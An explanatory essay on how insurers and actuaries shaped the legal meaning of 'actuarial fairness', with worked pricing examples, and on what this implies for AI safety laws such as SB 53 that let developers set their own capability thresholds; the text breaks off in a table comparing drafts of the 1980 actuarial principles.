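# How Regulated Firms Shape the Technical Definitions Used to Certify AI Safety

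## How technical definitions come to carry legal weight

Many laws require a product to be fair or safe without specifying how to measure fairness or safety. The regulated firms, their trade groups or the experts they pay often take a leading part in wording the measure, and the result is an industry-authored definition. American insurers have worked under such definitions for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face laws with a similar structure.

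Two statutes show how a legal standard can depend on technical judgments made outside the statute. The Vermont General Assembly's *Rate standards* forbids insurance rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Whether a rate passes depends on a forecast of what each group of customers will cost, which is produced by actuaries, the specialists who estimate such costs for insurers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But large developers choose which test results reveal such a risk. They must publish a document describing the thresholds they use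 to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the law sets no such thresholds itself.

### Pools, premiums and risk classes

Insurance works by pooling risk. Suppose that 1,000 drivers each face a 5 percent chance of a $10,000 crash this year. Each driver will lose either nothing or $10,000, but the group can expect about 50 crashes and $500,000 in losses. In roughly two years out of three, the total will be within 14 percent of that figure. With 100,000 drivers, that 14 percent shrinks to 1.4 percent, as long as one crash does not make another more likely. An insurer can therefore charge each driver a fixed price, called the premium, and pay for the crashes out of the pool. The premium has to cover the expected loss per driver ($500 here), the insurer's expenses, and a profit.

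Some drivers are riskier than others. If half of them have a 3 percent chance of crashing and half a 7 percent chance, the insurer can charge everyone $500 or sort them into two risk classes and charge $300 and $700, before expenses. Insurers call this sorting risk classification, and competition gives them a reason to do it. A rival that can tell the groups apart will offer the safer drivers $300, leaving the insurer that still charges $500 with the customers who cost $700 on average. Economists call this adverse selection. State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its general counsel, Kay Noonan, gave adverse selection as a reason for pricing by risk in the meeting materials collected in NAIC's *Special (EX) Committee on Race and Insurance Property/Casualty Workstream* (2024).

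Under the Vermont statute, a rate is excessive if it yields unreasonably high profits or carries unreasonably high expenses, and inadequate if it brings in too little to pay claims or threatens competition. Rates are unfairly discriminatory when price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". A $400 price gap between two classes of driver passes this test if their expected costs also differ by $400. The test reflects the principle of actuarial fairness, that customers should pay the expected cost of the risk they bring. Separate provisions override the cost test for particular factors. Most states bar insurers from basing rates on race, religion or national origin, however well those might predict losses.

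### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination has a much broader meaning in civil rights law, where it includes both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and a claimant has to prove intent. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or model that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group more than others, even if no one intended it.

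The US Supreme Court established disparate impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). An employer required a high school diploma or a skills test for certain jobs and applied the requirement to all races alike. The Court found that the requirement disproportionately excluded minority applicants and was unrelated to job performance, and held that good intentions did not make it lawful. In a modern case, the claimant usually has to show first that a practice causes a disparity. The defendant then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the need with less disparity.

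The same price list can be lawful under one of the two bodies of law and unlawful under the other. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, told the 2024 NAIC meeting about two policyholders who pay $120 and $100. Gordon argued that neither is overpaying, because each price reflects that person's expected losses. Someone bringing a disparate-impact claim would ask who pays the $120, and whether the insurer could predict losses about as well with less disparity between groups.

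Gordon urged regulators to keep the long-standing definitions, partly so that insurers would not face different standards in state and federal courts. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who presented the consumer perspective, replied in effect that "unfair discrimination" means whatever a legislature decides. They also disagreed about proxy discrimination, the use of a permitted factor as a stand-in for a forbidden one. Only Gordon's definition requires intent. The difference is large when a statistical model selects the factors, because a model has no intent.

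Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed them to eliminate it from their rules and enforcement. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026), deleting an "effects test" that, according to the consumer advocates at NCLC, dated from 1977. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to rescind its own test. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that this would leave courts to work out the standard without agency rules. But fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, and the fair housing group NFHA (2026) welcomed the step. In October two organizations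 sued over the credit rule, their lawyers announced in NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

### Evaluations, benchmarks, thresholds, audits and certificates

AI regulation has its own measurement terms, which people often wrongly use interchangeably. A developer might want to know whether its model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

An evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what a model can do. The developer might ask biologists to spend a week trying to extract dangerous instructions from it, or compare how novices perform with and without its help. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule so that anyone can compare models' scores. The developer also needs a threshold, which is the level of capability that triggers a consequence such as extra safeguards or a delayed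 release. Test results can't determine the threshold, because choosing it means deciding how much risk to accept.

An audit is an examination of the developer or its system against stated criteria, ideally by someone independent. A certificate is a document in which a certifying body attests that the product or firm met those criteria on a given date. Suppose the developer sets its danger threshold at 80 percent on a biology benchmark and its model scores 74. An honest auditor can confirm the score, and a certifier can attest that the model falls below that threshold, even if nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 80 percent.

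The legislature set the thresholds in SB 53 that determine who must comply. It defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and placed the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But each developer sets its own capability thresholds, which bear on whether a model is dangerous.

### How a private definition gains legal force

A trade group's definition is not legally binding by itself. The most direct way to give it legal force is to refer to it in a statute. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Rate standards*, an unreasonably low rate can count as inadequate if it violates "actuarial principles, practices, or soundness". The statute does not list those principles, so a court or regulator applying the clause has to look to the actuarial profession for them.

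A safe harbor protects a firm from liability or enforcement if it meets a stated standard. California's SB 53 has one for incident reporting. If the state's emergency services office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, a developer can choose to follow that instead, and the state will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates SB 53. This safe harbor requires a federal standard, but others can protect firms that follow standards they wrote themselves.

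European product law uses a related device, the presumption of conformity. Under the AI Act's *Article 40*, regulators presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to European technical standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. The presumption applies only to requirements that the standards cover. If a requirement concerns discrimination and a standard does not cover it, conforming to that standard does not show that the system meets the requirement. Companies depend heavily on these standards. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, partly to make sure that firms had the standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

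A definition can also gain legal force without appearing in a statute. State officials who review insurance rates check whether the insurer's rating factors correlate with losses, and the NAIC handbook for reviewers links unfair discrimination to "cost-based pricing". Examiners who follow the handbook put that interpretation into practice. If someone then challenges the decision, a judge without actuarial training may defer to the regulator's technical judgment. Scholars use the term "legal endogeneity" for the broader pattern in which organizations' own ideas of compliance become the law's. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The ruling does not govern state courts reviewing state insurance regulators, and federal judges may still give weight to an agency's technical findings.

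A firm's legal protection is stronger when opponents cannot rebut it. Conclusive protection settles the question once the firm meets the condition, while rebuttable protection lets an opponent present evidence that the firm broke the law anyway. Insurance statutes contain both kinds. Under Vermont's conclusive rule, "a rate in a competitive market is not excessive", so a customer who objects to the price would have to argue that the market is not competitive.

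Under the Arizona Legislature's *Rate standards*, regulators presume that competition keeps rates from being excessive. They also presume that the market is competitive, unless the state's insurance director holds a hearing and finds otherwise after weighing factors such as the number of insurers, their market shares and how easily new ones can enter. The director's order lapses within a year unless the director holds another hearing and renews it. Insurers' protection can therefore be rebutted, but doing so takes a willing official and repeated effort.

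The Arizona and North Carolina statutes both make their tests for unfair discrimination close to conclusive. Both accept a gap between two rates within a class as long as it equitably matches the difference in what the insurer expects to pay in losses and expenses. The word "equitably" leaves some room for argument, but the statutes create no presumption that could be rebutted with evidence about who ends up paying more.

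### Capture, and why regulators ask industry anyway

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulated firms bend rules or regulators to their own benefit. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of the idea in 1971, concluding that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). The reasoning is that a rule that costs each consumer a few dollars may be worth millions to a handful of firms, so the firms organize and the consumers do not. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points to gaps in expertise, officials who move between agencies and firms, and control over the agenda, none of which requires bribery. Other scholars describe a "cognitive" form of capture, in which regulators come to think as the industry thinks. A shared technical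 definition would be a natural way for this to happen.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner identified a form of regulatory capture that fits technical rules especially well. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) defines information capture as gaining control over a regulatory decision through an excess of information and the cost of dealing with it. US agencies have to consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and nobody has to keep a comment short or digestible. As the record fills with technical detail, groups with less money can no longer afford to read it and drop out, leaving fewer people to challenge weak material. The outcome then tends to favor those who stayed. Unlike older kinds of capture, this can happen when officials are determined to resist, and even when the dominant firms have no plan to manipulate anything.

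*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone are a route to information capture. It does not extend that finding to rulemaking as a whole, and I would not either, because it counted citations in written comments, whereas Wagner's account also includes meetings, telephone calls and petitions after a rule is issued. Tran and colleagues also cite Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

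Regulators have good reasons to consult industry experts. Firms hold the loss records and the models, and they employ the engineers. A regulator who drafts a standard without them may require something impossible or measure the wrong thing. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Common standards can also open markets, since buyers and sellers know what to expect of a product. But the people best able to write the measure also have a financial stake in it. Dickinson treats this as a reason to pass fewer technology-specific laws and rely on general ones, such as the law of negligence. Wagner would instead fix the process, for example by having courts defer less to an agency when the interest groups engaged in its rulemaking were badly unbalanced.

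### Four conditions for a regulatory shield

Industry authorship alone, then, is not an objection. An industry-authored definition becomes a regulatory shield only if it meets four conditions:

1. Regulated firms, their trade groups or their paid experts led the drafting.
2. Meeting the definition lowers a firm's legal exposure.
3. The definition omits a harm that the rule targeted.
4. Outsiders cannot readily contest or revise it.

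These are hypotheses to test separately in each case. Successive drafts and voting records might show that a firm led the drafting, but a seat on the committee does not. Legal exposure has to be established from statutes and decisions, and a benchmark that no regulator or court consults offers no protection. The omitted harm is usually the hardest to establish, because it depends on what lawmakers were trying to prevent. A cost-based definition of unfair discrimination omits nothing if they wanted to stop insurers from charging arbitrary prices, but it omits the central harm if they wanted women and men to pay the same. A formal right to comment or sue does not make a definition contestable if using that right requires data that only the firm holds, or more money than any opponent has.

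A definition can meet three of the conditions and still be good. Suppose manufacturers write a fire standard for electric heaters, compliance reduces their liability, and outsiders have almost no way to amend it. The standard is not a shield if it covers the fires lawmakers worried about.

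## What actuarial fairness means and what it leaves open

Actuarial fairness starts from a formula for the price of a policy. When a loss of known size either happens or does not:

premium = probability of loss × size of loss + expenses

A driver whose expected loss is $500 pays $600 if selling and running the policy costs another $100. When losses vary in size, the insurer calculates the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, by Heras, Pradier and Teira, gives the example of a policy with an 81 percent chance of costing the insurer nothing, an 18 percent chance of costing 50 and a 1 percent chance of costing 100, which makes the expected loss 10.

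Writers on insurance usually trace the modern phrase to the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Arrow imagined a company that charges each buyer exactly the average medical cost it will reimburse, and asked whether people would gain from buying such a policy. Most people dislike risk, so they would rather pay $500 for certain than face a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000. Arrow noted that they would even buy an "actuarially unfair policy" if the extra charge was small enough. "Fair" means the same here as in a fair bet. It describes the terms between one company and one buyer, and leaves open whether two buyers should pay different prices.

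Later in the article Arrow did compare buyers, arguing that for insurance to bring its full social benefit, it would need "a maximum possible discrimination of risks", with higher premiums for groups that fall ill more often. That is a claim about economic efficiency. The moral version holds that customers should pay for their own risk and nobody else's. Frees and Huang (2021) characterize fairness this way in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* when a for-profit company sells policies to individuals. The moral version follows from the formula only if we add the premise that people ought to bear the cost of their own risk. Someone can accept the formula and reject that premise, for example when an illness is hereditary.

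The moral idea is older than the formula. Heras and colleagues trace it to Aristotle's account of just exchange, which the 16th-century theologian Domingo de Soto extended to risky ventures by arguing that partners should divide the proceeds in proportion to the risks they took. A century later, Blaise Pascal and Christiaan Huygens worked out how gamblers should split the stakes when a game ends early. Their answer, a probability-weighted average, became the formula for a fair premium.

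But the formula requires probabilities, and the early mortality tables gave very different ones. Across the tables that Heras and colleagues compared, life expectancy at age six ranged from 19 to 48 years, and the highest price for an annuity (a yearly income for life) at that age was about 80 percent above the lowest. Some of the spread came from real differences between populations, and some tables served purposes other than pricing, but an insurer still had to pick a table. In the early 1780s, many subscribers to a widows' pension fund in Hannover refused to pay, arguing that the fund had miscalculated its rates and cheated them. Widows already drawing pensions replied that everyone had knowingly entered an uncertain transaction, and the jurists who heard the case took a similar view.

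Heras and colleagues conjecture that the language of fair prices survived as marketing, because it let life insurers attract healthy customers with cheaper cover. The tables that British companies agreed to share in the 1880s described certain healthy white men, and everyone else paid more than their risk warranted. A later article, *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024), defends the jurists' kind of fairness, in which a fair price is the one both parties agree on when they are equally uncertain. Equal uncertainty is hard to achieve if the insurer holds far more data than the customer.

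### One pool and three price lists

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women and has no expenses besides claims. High-mileage drivers cost $1,000 a year on average and low-mileage drivers $250, regardless of sex. Sixty percent of the men and 20 percent of the women are high-mileage drivers. The insurer could sort its customers by sex, by mileage or not at all.

| Drivers | Number | Expected cost | Price by sex | Price by mileage | Single rate |
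|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-mileage men | 600 | $1,000 | $700 | $1,000 | $550 |
| Low-mileage men | 400 | $250 | $700 | $250 | $550 |
| High-mileage women | 200 | $1,000 | $400 | $1,000 | $550 |
| Low-mileage women | 800 | $250 | $400 | $250 | $550 |

Each price list raises $1.1 million, the customers' total expected cost, and charges each customer the average expected cost of their class. Yet a low-mileage man pays $700, $250 or $550, depending on the list. The insurer could defend any of these prices as actuarially fair, because the principle ties prices to classes without determining how to define them.

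The example follows an argument from American lawsuits of the 1980s. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) reports that the plaintiffs said women's car insurance claims cost less because women drove less, so mileage was the legitimate factor and sex was only a rough stand-in for it.

A defender of actuarial fairness could answer that the insurer should choose the classes that predict cost best, which in this example means mileage. Mileage accounts for all of the variance in expected cost here, and sex for only a sixth. Under sex-based prices, low-mileage drivers would pay $500 on average, twice what they cost. But no real factor accounts for all of the variance. High-mileage drivers differ in when and where they drive, and each further split produces another price list on which every class pays its average cost. Better information also costs money,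 and an insurer can check a customer's sex more easily than their mileage. Barry and Charpentier quote a 1977 warning that underwriters adopt "cheap screening indicators" in place of solid information.

After a switch to mileage, men would also still pay $700 on average and women $400. Within each sex, premiums would fall for low-mileage drivers and rise for high-mileage drivers. The switch might satisfy a regulator who objects to judging individuals by their sex, but one concerned about disparate impact might still object to the $300 gap.

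### Homogeneity and credibility

Actuaries want classes to be homogeneous, meaning that their members have similar expected costs. They also want classes to be credible, meaning large enough for past losses to be a reliable guide to future ones. The American Academy of Actuaries included both aims in its 1980 principles. The aims conflict because splitting a class makes the members of each new class more alike but leaves fewer of them.

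If 100 drivers in a class each have a 5 percent chance of crashing in a year, the insurer should expect five crashes a year, but in about three years out of four the number will fall between three and seven. One year's record could therefore make average drivers look like 3 percent or 7 percent risks. The number of classes also grows quickly as rating factors are added. Ten factors with four levels each give over a million combinations, so an insurer with a million customers would have less than one customer per class on average.

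Actuaries deal with thin data partly by blending. They give the class's own record a weight, Z, between 0 and 1, which rises with the amount of data behind it:

estimated cost = Z × class average + (1 − Z) × wider average

If the class has a crash rate of 9 percent, the wider pool has a rate of 5 percent and Z is 0.3, the class's estimated rate is 6.2 percent. Premiums for members of small classes therefore depend partly on the records of people outside the class.

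Another method is regression. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, introduces risk classification through Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts such as the number of claims. In its simplest form, the model assumes each factor multiplies the expected number of claims by the same amount, whatever the other factors are. The insurer in the example then estimates 30 multipliers and a base rate instead of a million averages. If the assumption is wrong, some groups will pay too much or too little, even if the model fits well overall.

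Barry and Charpentier describe the ideal that this work aims at. Let Y be a customer's loss, and let Θ be a variable that perfectly describes the customer's risk. The variance of losses then splits in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

The last term is the variation in expected cost between customers, who bear it through different premiums. The insurer bears the term before it, which is the luck that remains even when the insurer knows each customer's risk exactly, though in practice nobody ever observes Θ.

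Finer classes probably do not approach a person's true risk. A 40-year-old nurse with an old car and a long commute belongs to many groups with different crash rates, and nothing in the data makes one of them the correct group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, cite the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham's version: "No one has a true expected loss". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that actuarial fairness is a theoretical construct that cannot be used in practice to judge whether a personalized risk model is fair.

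Someone therefore has to choose the classes, and the choice also affects discrimination. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) examines what happens when an insurer merges classes to meet an anti-discrimination criterion. Up to a threshold, prices can meet the criterion and still match risk, but tightening the criterion any further makes them less accurate. A regulator can measure the loss of accuracy but still has to decide how much to accept.

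### The case for pricing by risk

The best-known argument for pricing by risk is adverse selection. Suppose the insurer in the example charges everyone $550 and customers are free to go without cover. Low-mileage drivers would pay more than twice their expected cost. If half of them leave, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to $679, and the insurer has to raise its price to match. That drives out more low-mileage drivers, until all of them are uninsured and the high-mileage drivers pay $1,000, with no subsidy. *Loss Data Analytics* calls this the adverse selection spiral, or death spiral.

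Solvency matters because insurers set prices before losses occur. An insurer that kept charging $550 after every low-mileage driver had left would lose $360,000 a year on the 800 who remained. If it went bankrupt, customers with valid claims might go unpaid. Regulators therefore have a reason to care about accurate forecasts that is unrelated to what individuals deserve. That reason doesn't favor a particular set of classes, though, since all three price lists cover the pool's costs as long as the mix of customers stays the same.

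Prices can also change behavior. People with insurance have less reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard, and insurers counter this with discounts for installing sprinklers or not smoking. The argument from incentives supports only pricing factors that customers can control, so it supports charging by mileage, which gives people a reason to drive less, but not charging by sex.

Insurers' critics sometimes underestimate the moral objection to cross-subsidies. At a single rate of $550, each low-mileage driver pays $300 more than they cost, and each high-mileage driver pays $450 less. Some poor drivers will therefore subsidize rich ones. If a society wants to help people with high premiums, taxes can at least take income into account.

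### When adverse selection is a real threat

Low-risk customers can leave an insurer by going without cover or by moving to a competitor. Compulsory cover keeps them in the market, but a rival that still prices by mileage can attract them with a lower price. If every insurer is banned from pricing by mileage, rivals can no longer do this, but customers can still drop their cover where it is voluntary. The threat of adverse selection is greatest when cover is voluntary and customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. When cover is compulsory and no insurer may use the factor, most of the argument disappears. Fröhlich and Williamson go further and say that adverse selection cannot occur in public insurance, because participation is compulsory.

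Private insurers can get around a ban on charging groups different rates by refusing customers, advertising selectively or using correlated factors. In 1884 Massachusetts banned life insurers from charging Black and white customers different rates. Barry and Charpentier recount that Frederick Hoffman, with the support of the insurer Prudential, published a book in 1896 arguing that equal rates would be statistically inequitable and that insurers could comply only by refusing Black applicants. A law that controls prices but doesn't require insurers to sell can leave people without insurance.

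Even without such evasion, price limits can damage a market. Frees and Huang cite a 1991 study that documented harm to car insurance in Massachusetts from "rate suppression", which holds down the average price, and "rate compression", which narrows the differences between what customers pay. They describe both as threats to competition. But because Massachusetts did both, its experience is weak evidence against a ban that leaves insurers free to collect the full cost of the pool.

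Cautious people may buy more insurance and also have fewer accidents, a pattern called advantageous selection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, points out that this undermines a standard justification for compulsory insurance. If this pattern predominates, a mandate may just transfer money from cautious people to overconfident ones. Whether low-risk customers would leave therefore depends on the market.

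This does not answer the objection to subsidies, which is if anything stronger when low-mileage drivers cannot opt out, but it does limit how far insurers can use adverse selection to justify a factor. The idea of actuarial fairness has nonetheless spread beyond competitive markets. Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, cites its influence on public insurance reforms as a reason to examine it as a moral principle.

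### Solidarity

Solidarity is the usual alternative to actuarial fairness. Chalkias (2025), in *That's Not Fair*, describes it as using everyone's premiums to help the few who suffer random misfortune through no fault of their own. All insurance does this to some extent, since even among equally careful drivers, those who do not crash pay for those who do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calls this chance solidarity, and distinguishes it from subsidies for people with higher risks (risk solidarity) or lower incomes (income solidarity). Actuarial fairness is compatible with chance solidarity, so the dispute is over risk solidarity. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) places prices on a continuum between actuarial fairness and solidarity.

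Where people stand on the continuum depends on the product. Frees and Huang observe that many countries treat health insurance as a social good and guarantee everyone some level of care, while life insurance is more often an ordinary purchase. Insurers' employees tend to see insurance as an economic product that they should price by risk, but consumer advocates are more likely to see it as something everyone needs, especially when buying it is compulsory.

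The line between a subsidy and a deal that benefits everyone is less clear than either side suggests. Arrow observed that a plan with the same premium for everyone also insures its members against becoming high-risk. A healthy 30-year-old pays more than their current expected cost, but in return a later illness will not raise their premium.

Larger pools can also be cheaper to run. In *Better Together?*, Donahue and Barocas (2021) study how far a shared pool can subsidize high-risk members before low-risk members would do better by leaving. Suppose that running any pool costs $240,000 a year. In a separate pool, the 1,200 low-mileage drivers would each pay $450, made up of $250 for losses and $200 for running costs. The 800 high-mileage drivers would each pay $1,300 in their own pool. In a joint pool, low-mileage drivers could still pay $450, while the price for high-mileage drivers would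 fall to $1,000. Low-mileage drivers would cover more than their share of the losses but be no worse off than in a separate pool. The savings can be large. Arrow reported that in 1958 expenses took 51.6 percent of premium income on individual health policies and only 9.5 percent on group policies.

### Calibration and independence

Machine learning researchers have developed definitions of fairness that closely match the two insurance ideals. Fröhlich and Williamson compare them by treating a premium as a prediction of a customer's losses. Actuarial fairness then corresponds to calibration. Premiums are calibrated by sex if, among people who pay the same premium, men's and women's average losses each equal that premium. Solidarity corresponds to statistical independence, which requires premiums to have the same distribution in each group, so that you could not infer anything about someone's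 sex from their premium.

The mileage prices in the example are calibrated by sex because men and women who pay $1,000 both cost $1,000 on average, and those who pay $250 both cost $250. But the prices are not independent of sex, because 60 percent of men and only 20 percent of women pay the higher one. The single rate of $550 is independent of sex but not calibrated for each sex, since men cost $700 on average and women $400. No price list can meet both conditions here, because calibration by sex requires average premiums of $700 for men and $400 for women, while independence requires equal averages. Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates, a problem that arises in credit and criminal sentencing.

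Both criteria depend on which groups one compares. If the whole pool counts as a single group, calibration requires only that total premiums cover total losses, so charging everyone the same rate meets it. Fröhlich and Williamson note that calling such a rate actuarially fair would be odd, because it amounts to full solidarity. As the groups get smaller, calibration comes closer to requiring a separate price for every customer. Adding groups to the independence requirement instead pushes premiums toward a single rate, and if premiums have to be independent of every possible grouping, everyone pays the same.

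Another weakness of calibration as a legal test is that a firm achieves it almost automatically when it trains a model to predict losses as accurately as possible, according to Fröhlich and Williamson. A regulator who requires only calibration therefore asks for little beyond what a profit-seeking insurer would do anyway, though the test can still catch careless models. *Balance and fairness through multicalibration in nonlife insurance pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) starts from a related property, that premiums match claims within each group of customers who pay similar amounts, and adds a separate fairness condition.

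Fröhlich and Williamson suggest focusing on a more selective form of independence. Society would first decide which factors people should answer for, and premiums would then have to be independent of certain other factors among people who are alike in those respects. If drivers should answer for mileage but not for sex, the condition is:

premium independent of sex, given mileage

Pricing by mileage passes because a low-mileage man and a low-mileage woman both pay $250, while pricing by sex fails because the man pays $700 and the woman pays $400.

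The difficulty is deciding what people should be held responsible for. Life insurers did not widely charge smokers more until the 1980s, although researchers had known since the 1960s that smokers lived substantially shorter lives. Fröhlich and Williamson attribute the delay to the social acceptability of smoking. In a study summarized by The Society Pages, Barbara Kiviat found that insurers defended their use of credit scores because the scores predicted claims. Policymakers, however, wanted to know whether people were to blame for their scores, and sought exceptions for events such as the death of a spouse.

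### What machine learning changes

Barry and Charpentier sort the historical objections to insurance classifications by what critics thought was wrong. Some classes reflected prejudice and did not match real differences in risk. Other factors correlated with losses without causing them, as the plaintiffs in the 1980s said of sex. Still others predicted losses and seemed to cause them, but society refused to let insurers use them, as with genetic data in health insurance.

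Data can carry prejudices or mislead, even when machine learning seems to reduce prejudice by having an algorithm, rather than an actuary, select the factors. Barry and Charpentier give the example of a neural network from the 1990s that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because hospitals, knowing the danger, treated them faster. The model fitted its data extremely accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed care.

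Algorithms also make bans on particular factors less effective, because a model with enough other data can reconstruct much of what a banned factor would have contributed. An insurer's model without genetic test results might find substitutes in spending habits or even television viewing. A conference report from Australia's Actuaries Institute also concludes that models will act as proxies for protected status whenever that status predicts cost, so banning suspect traits is no longer enough. Because nobody intends this proxy discrimination, it would fall outside the insurance industry's narrower definition.

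A regulator could instead let insurers use the protected factor to correct prices. Barry and Charpentier illustrate the resulting dilemma with the European ban on pricing by sex. If insurers ignore sex, other factors will still reflect part of the difference, and average prices for men and women will differ. If insurers use sex to equalize the averages, otherwise identical men and women will pay different prices. Suppose the insurer in the example keeps a $750 difference between high and low mileage but charges both sexes $550 on average. A low-mileage man would then pay $100 and a low-mileage woman $400, although they cost the insurer the same.

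Insurers once defended a price as fair by pointing to the average for a group. With data from sensors in cars, they can present the price as a response to the individual's own behavior. Barry and Charpentier warn that if prices become more individual, the people an algorithm rates as riskiest may be unable to afford cover. In 2022, more individual pricing was still mostly a prospect. The studies they cite had found no significant change in pricing models and no new products beyond pilot projects.

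Individual prices may also be harder to challenge. Barry and Charpentier (2023) argue in *Melting contestation* that groups have won protection through public debate and sometimes lawsuits, whereas mathematical fairness tests take the list of protected groups as given. Low-mileage men could see in a printed table of rates that they all paid $700, and object together. If a personalized model set their premiums, each man might receive an accurate explanation of his own and never learn that the others had the same complaint.

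## How insurers and actuaries wrote and promoted the definition

In 1881 American life insurance corporations began to set different terms for Black and white customers. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) reports that Prudential and Metropolitan penalized Black policyholders and cited average death rates when civil rights activists objected. Cooperative insurers charged all members the same, whatever their age, health or race, so pricing by race was a commercial choice.

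The 1884 Massachusetts ban on pricing insurance by race began with a bill from Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative born in South Carolina before the Civil War. Opponents cited mortality statistics. Chappelle and his allies stressed that Black Americans could achieve equality in the future, and the bill passed. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey followed with bans that also applied regardless of differences in death rates.

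In 1899 New York prohibited life insurers from making any distinction between "individuals of the same class and equal expectation of life". Suppose an insurer charges a miner more than a teacher of the same age. Whether it has broken the rule depends on whether the two belong to the same class, and the insurer has already put them in different ones. Krippner points out in *Gendered Market Devices* that the law never defined "class". The phrase "equal expectation of life" does not help much, since no two people have exactly the same life expectancy.

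The quoted words only require insurers to treat similar customers the same way. Insurers also concluded that customers who are not similar must pay different prices, because otherwise some would pay other people's costs. Under that reading, a law requiring equal rates for women and men would force insurers to practice unfair discrimination. According to Krippner, state insurance codes today contain some version of the New York language. The Arizona and North Carolina statutes still compare rates within a class.

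Regulators loosened the rule further in 1955, when the NAIC commissioned a report that endorsed "premium grading". This practice let insurers treat large and small versions of the same policy as separate classes and charge different rates for them, which left almost no limit on what could define a class. Insurers brought out "preferred" policies for favored customers, and one life insurance executive warned that the industry was heading toward as many classes as individuals. Insurers gained most of the freedom, but they did not write the rule alone, since a legislature had left the key word undefined and regulators had endorsed a generous reading of it.

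Life insurers began to price by sex at about the same time, and Krippner connects the two changes. More women were buying insurance, and companies wanted to attract them with a discount. Women also tended to buy smaller policies, so insurers could recover the cost of the discount once they could charge more for those policies. Horan (2011), in *Actuarial Age*, reports that car insurers added sex to their rating factors in 1955 because young women drove the family car less often and under closer supervision.

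Life insurers were also dropping race from their life tables. Horan writes that most tables no longer used it by the 1950s, while Krippner dates the change to the 1960s. Decades later, insurers explained that racial gaps in mortality came from social conditions that could change, whereas the gap between the sexes was biological. Because this explanation came so long after the change, it is weak evidence of their original reasons.

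### The Academy's Statement of Principles

By the late 1970s insurers were defending sex-based prices in court and in Congress, and the actuarial profession decided to define a sound classification system. The task went to a committee of the American Academy of Actuaries, the profession's umbrella body in the United States. The committee's chairman, Bartley Munson, described the work in the Academy's *1980 Journal* (1980). The committee had 12 members and another 22 people on its subcommittees. It went through "untold drafts", sent one to the Academy's members in October 1979, and rewrote the text after receiving 38 letters. The Academy's board adopted the final version in June 1980.

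The Academy's members worked for state insurance departments, universities and labor unions as well as for insurers, and a growing share were consultants. It was not a trade association, but the committee asked actuaries for comments, and actuaries mostly earned their living from the practice under dispute. Munson thanked the members for their "lack of destructive dissent". The result fits the description of an industry-authored definition, although paid experts rather than companies took the leading role.

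The Society of Actuaries' *Risk Classification in the 1980's* (1980) contains a summary of the draft that Munson gave colleagues in April 1980, two months before adoption. The final text is the American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles*. They differ in several places:

| Point | Draft, in Munson's summary | Final Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose listed first | Fairness among the insured | Financial soundness |
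| Public opinion | "socially acceptable" | "acceptable to the public" |
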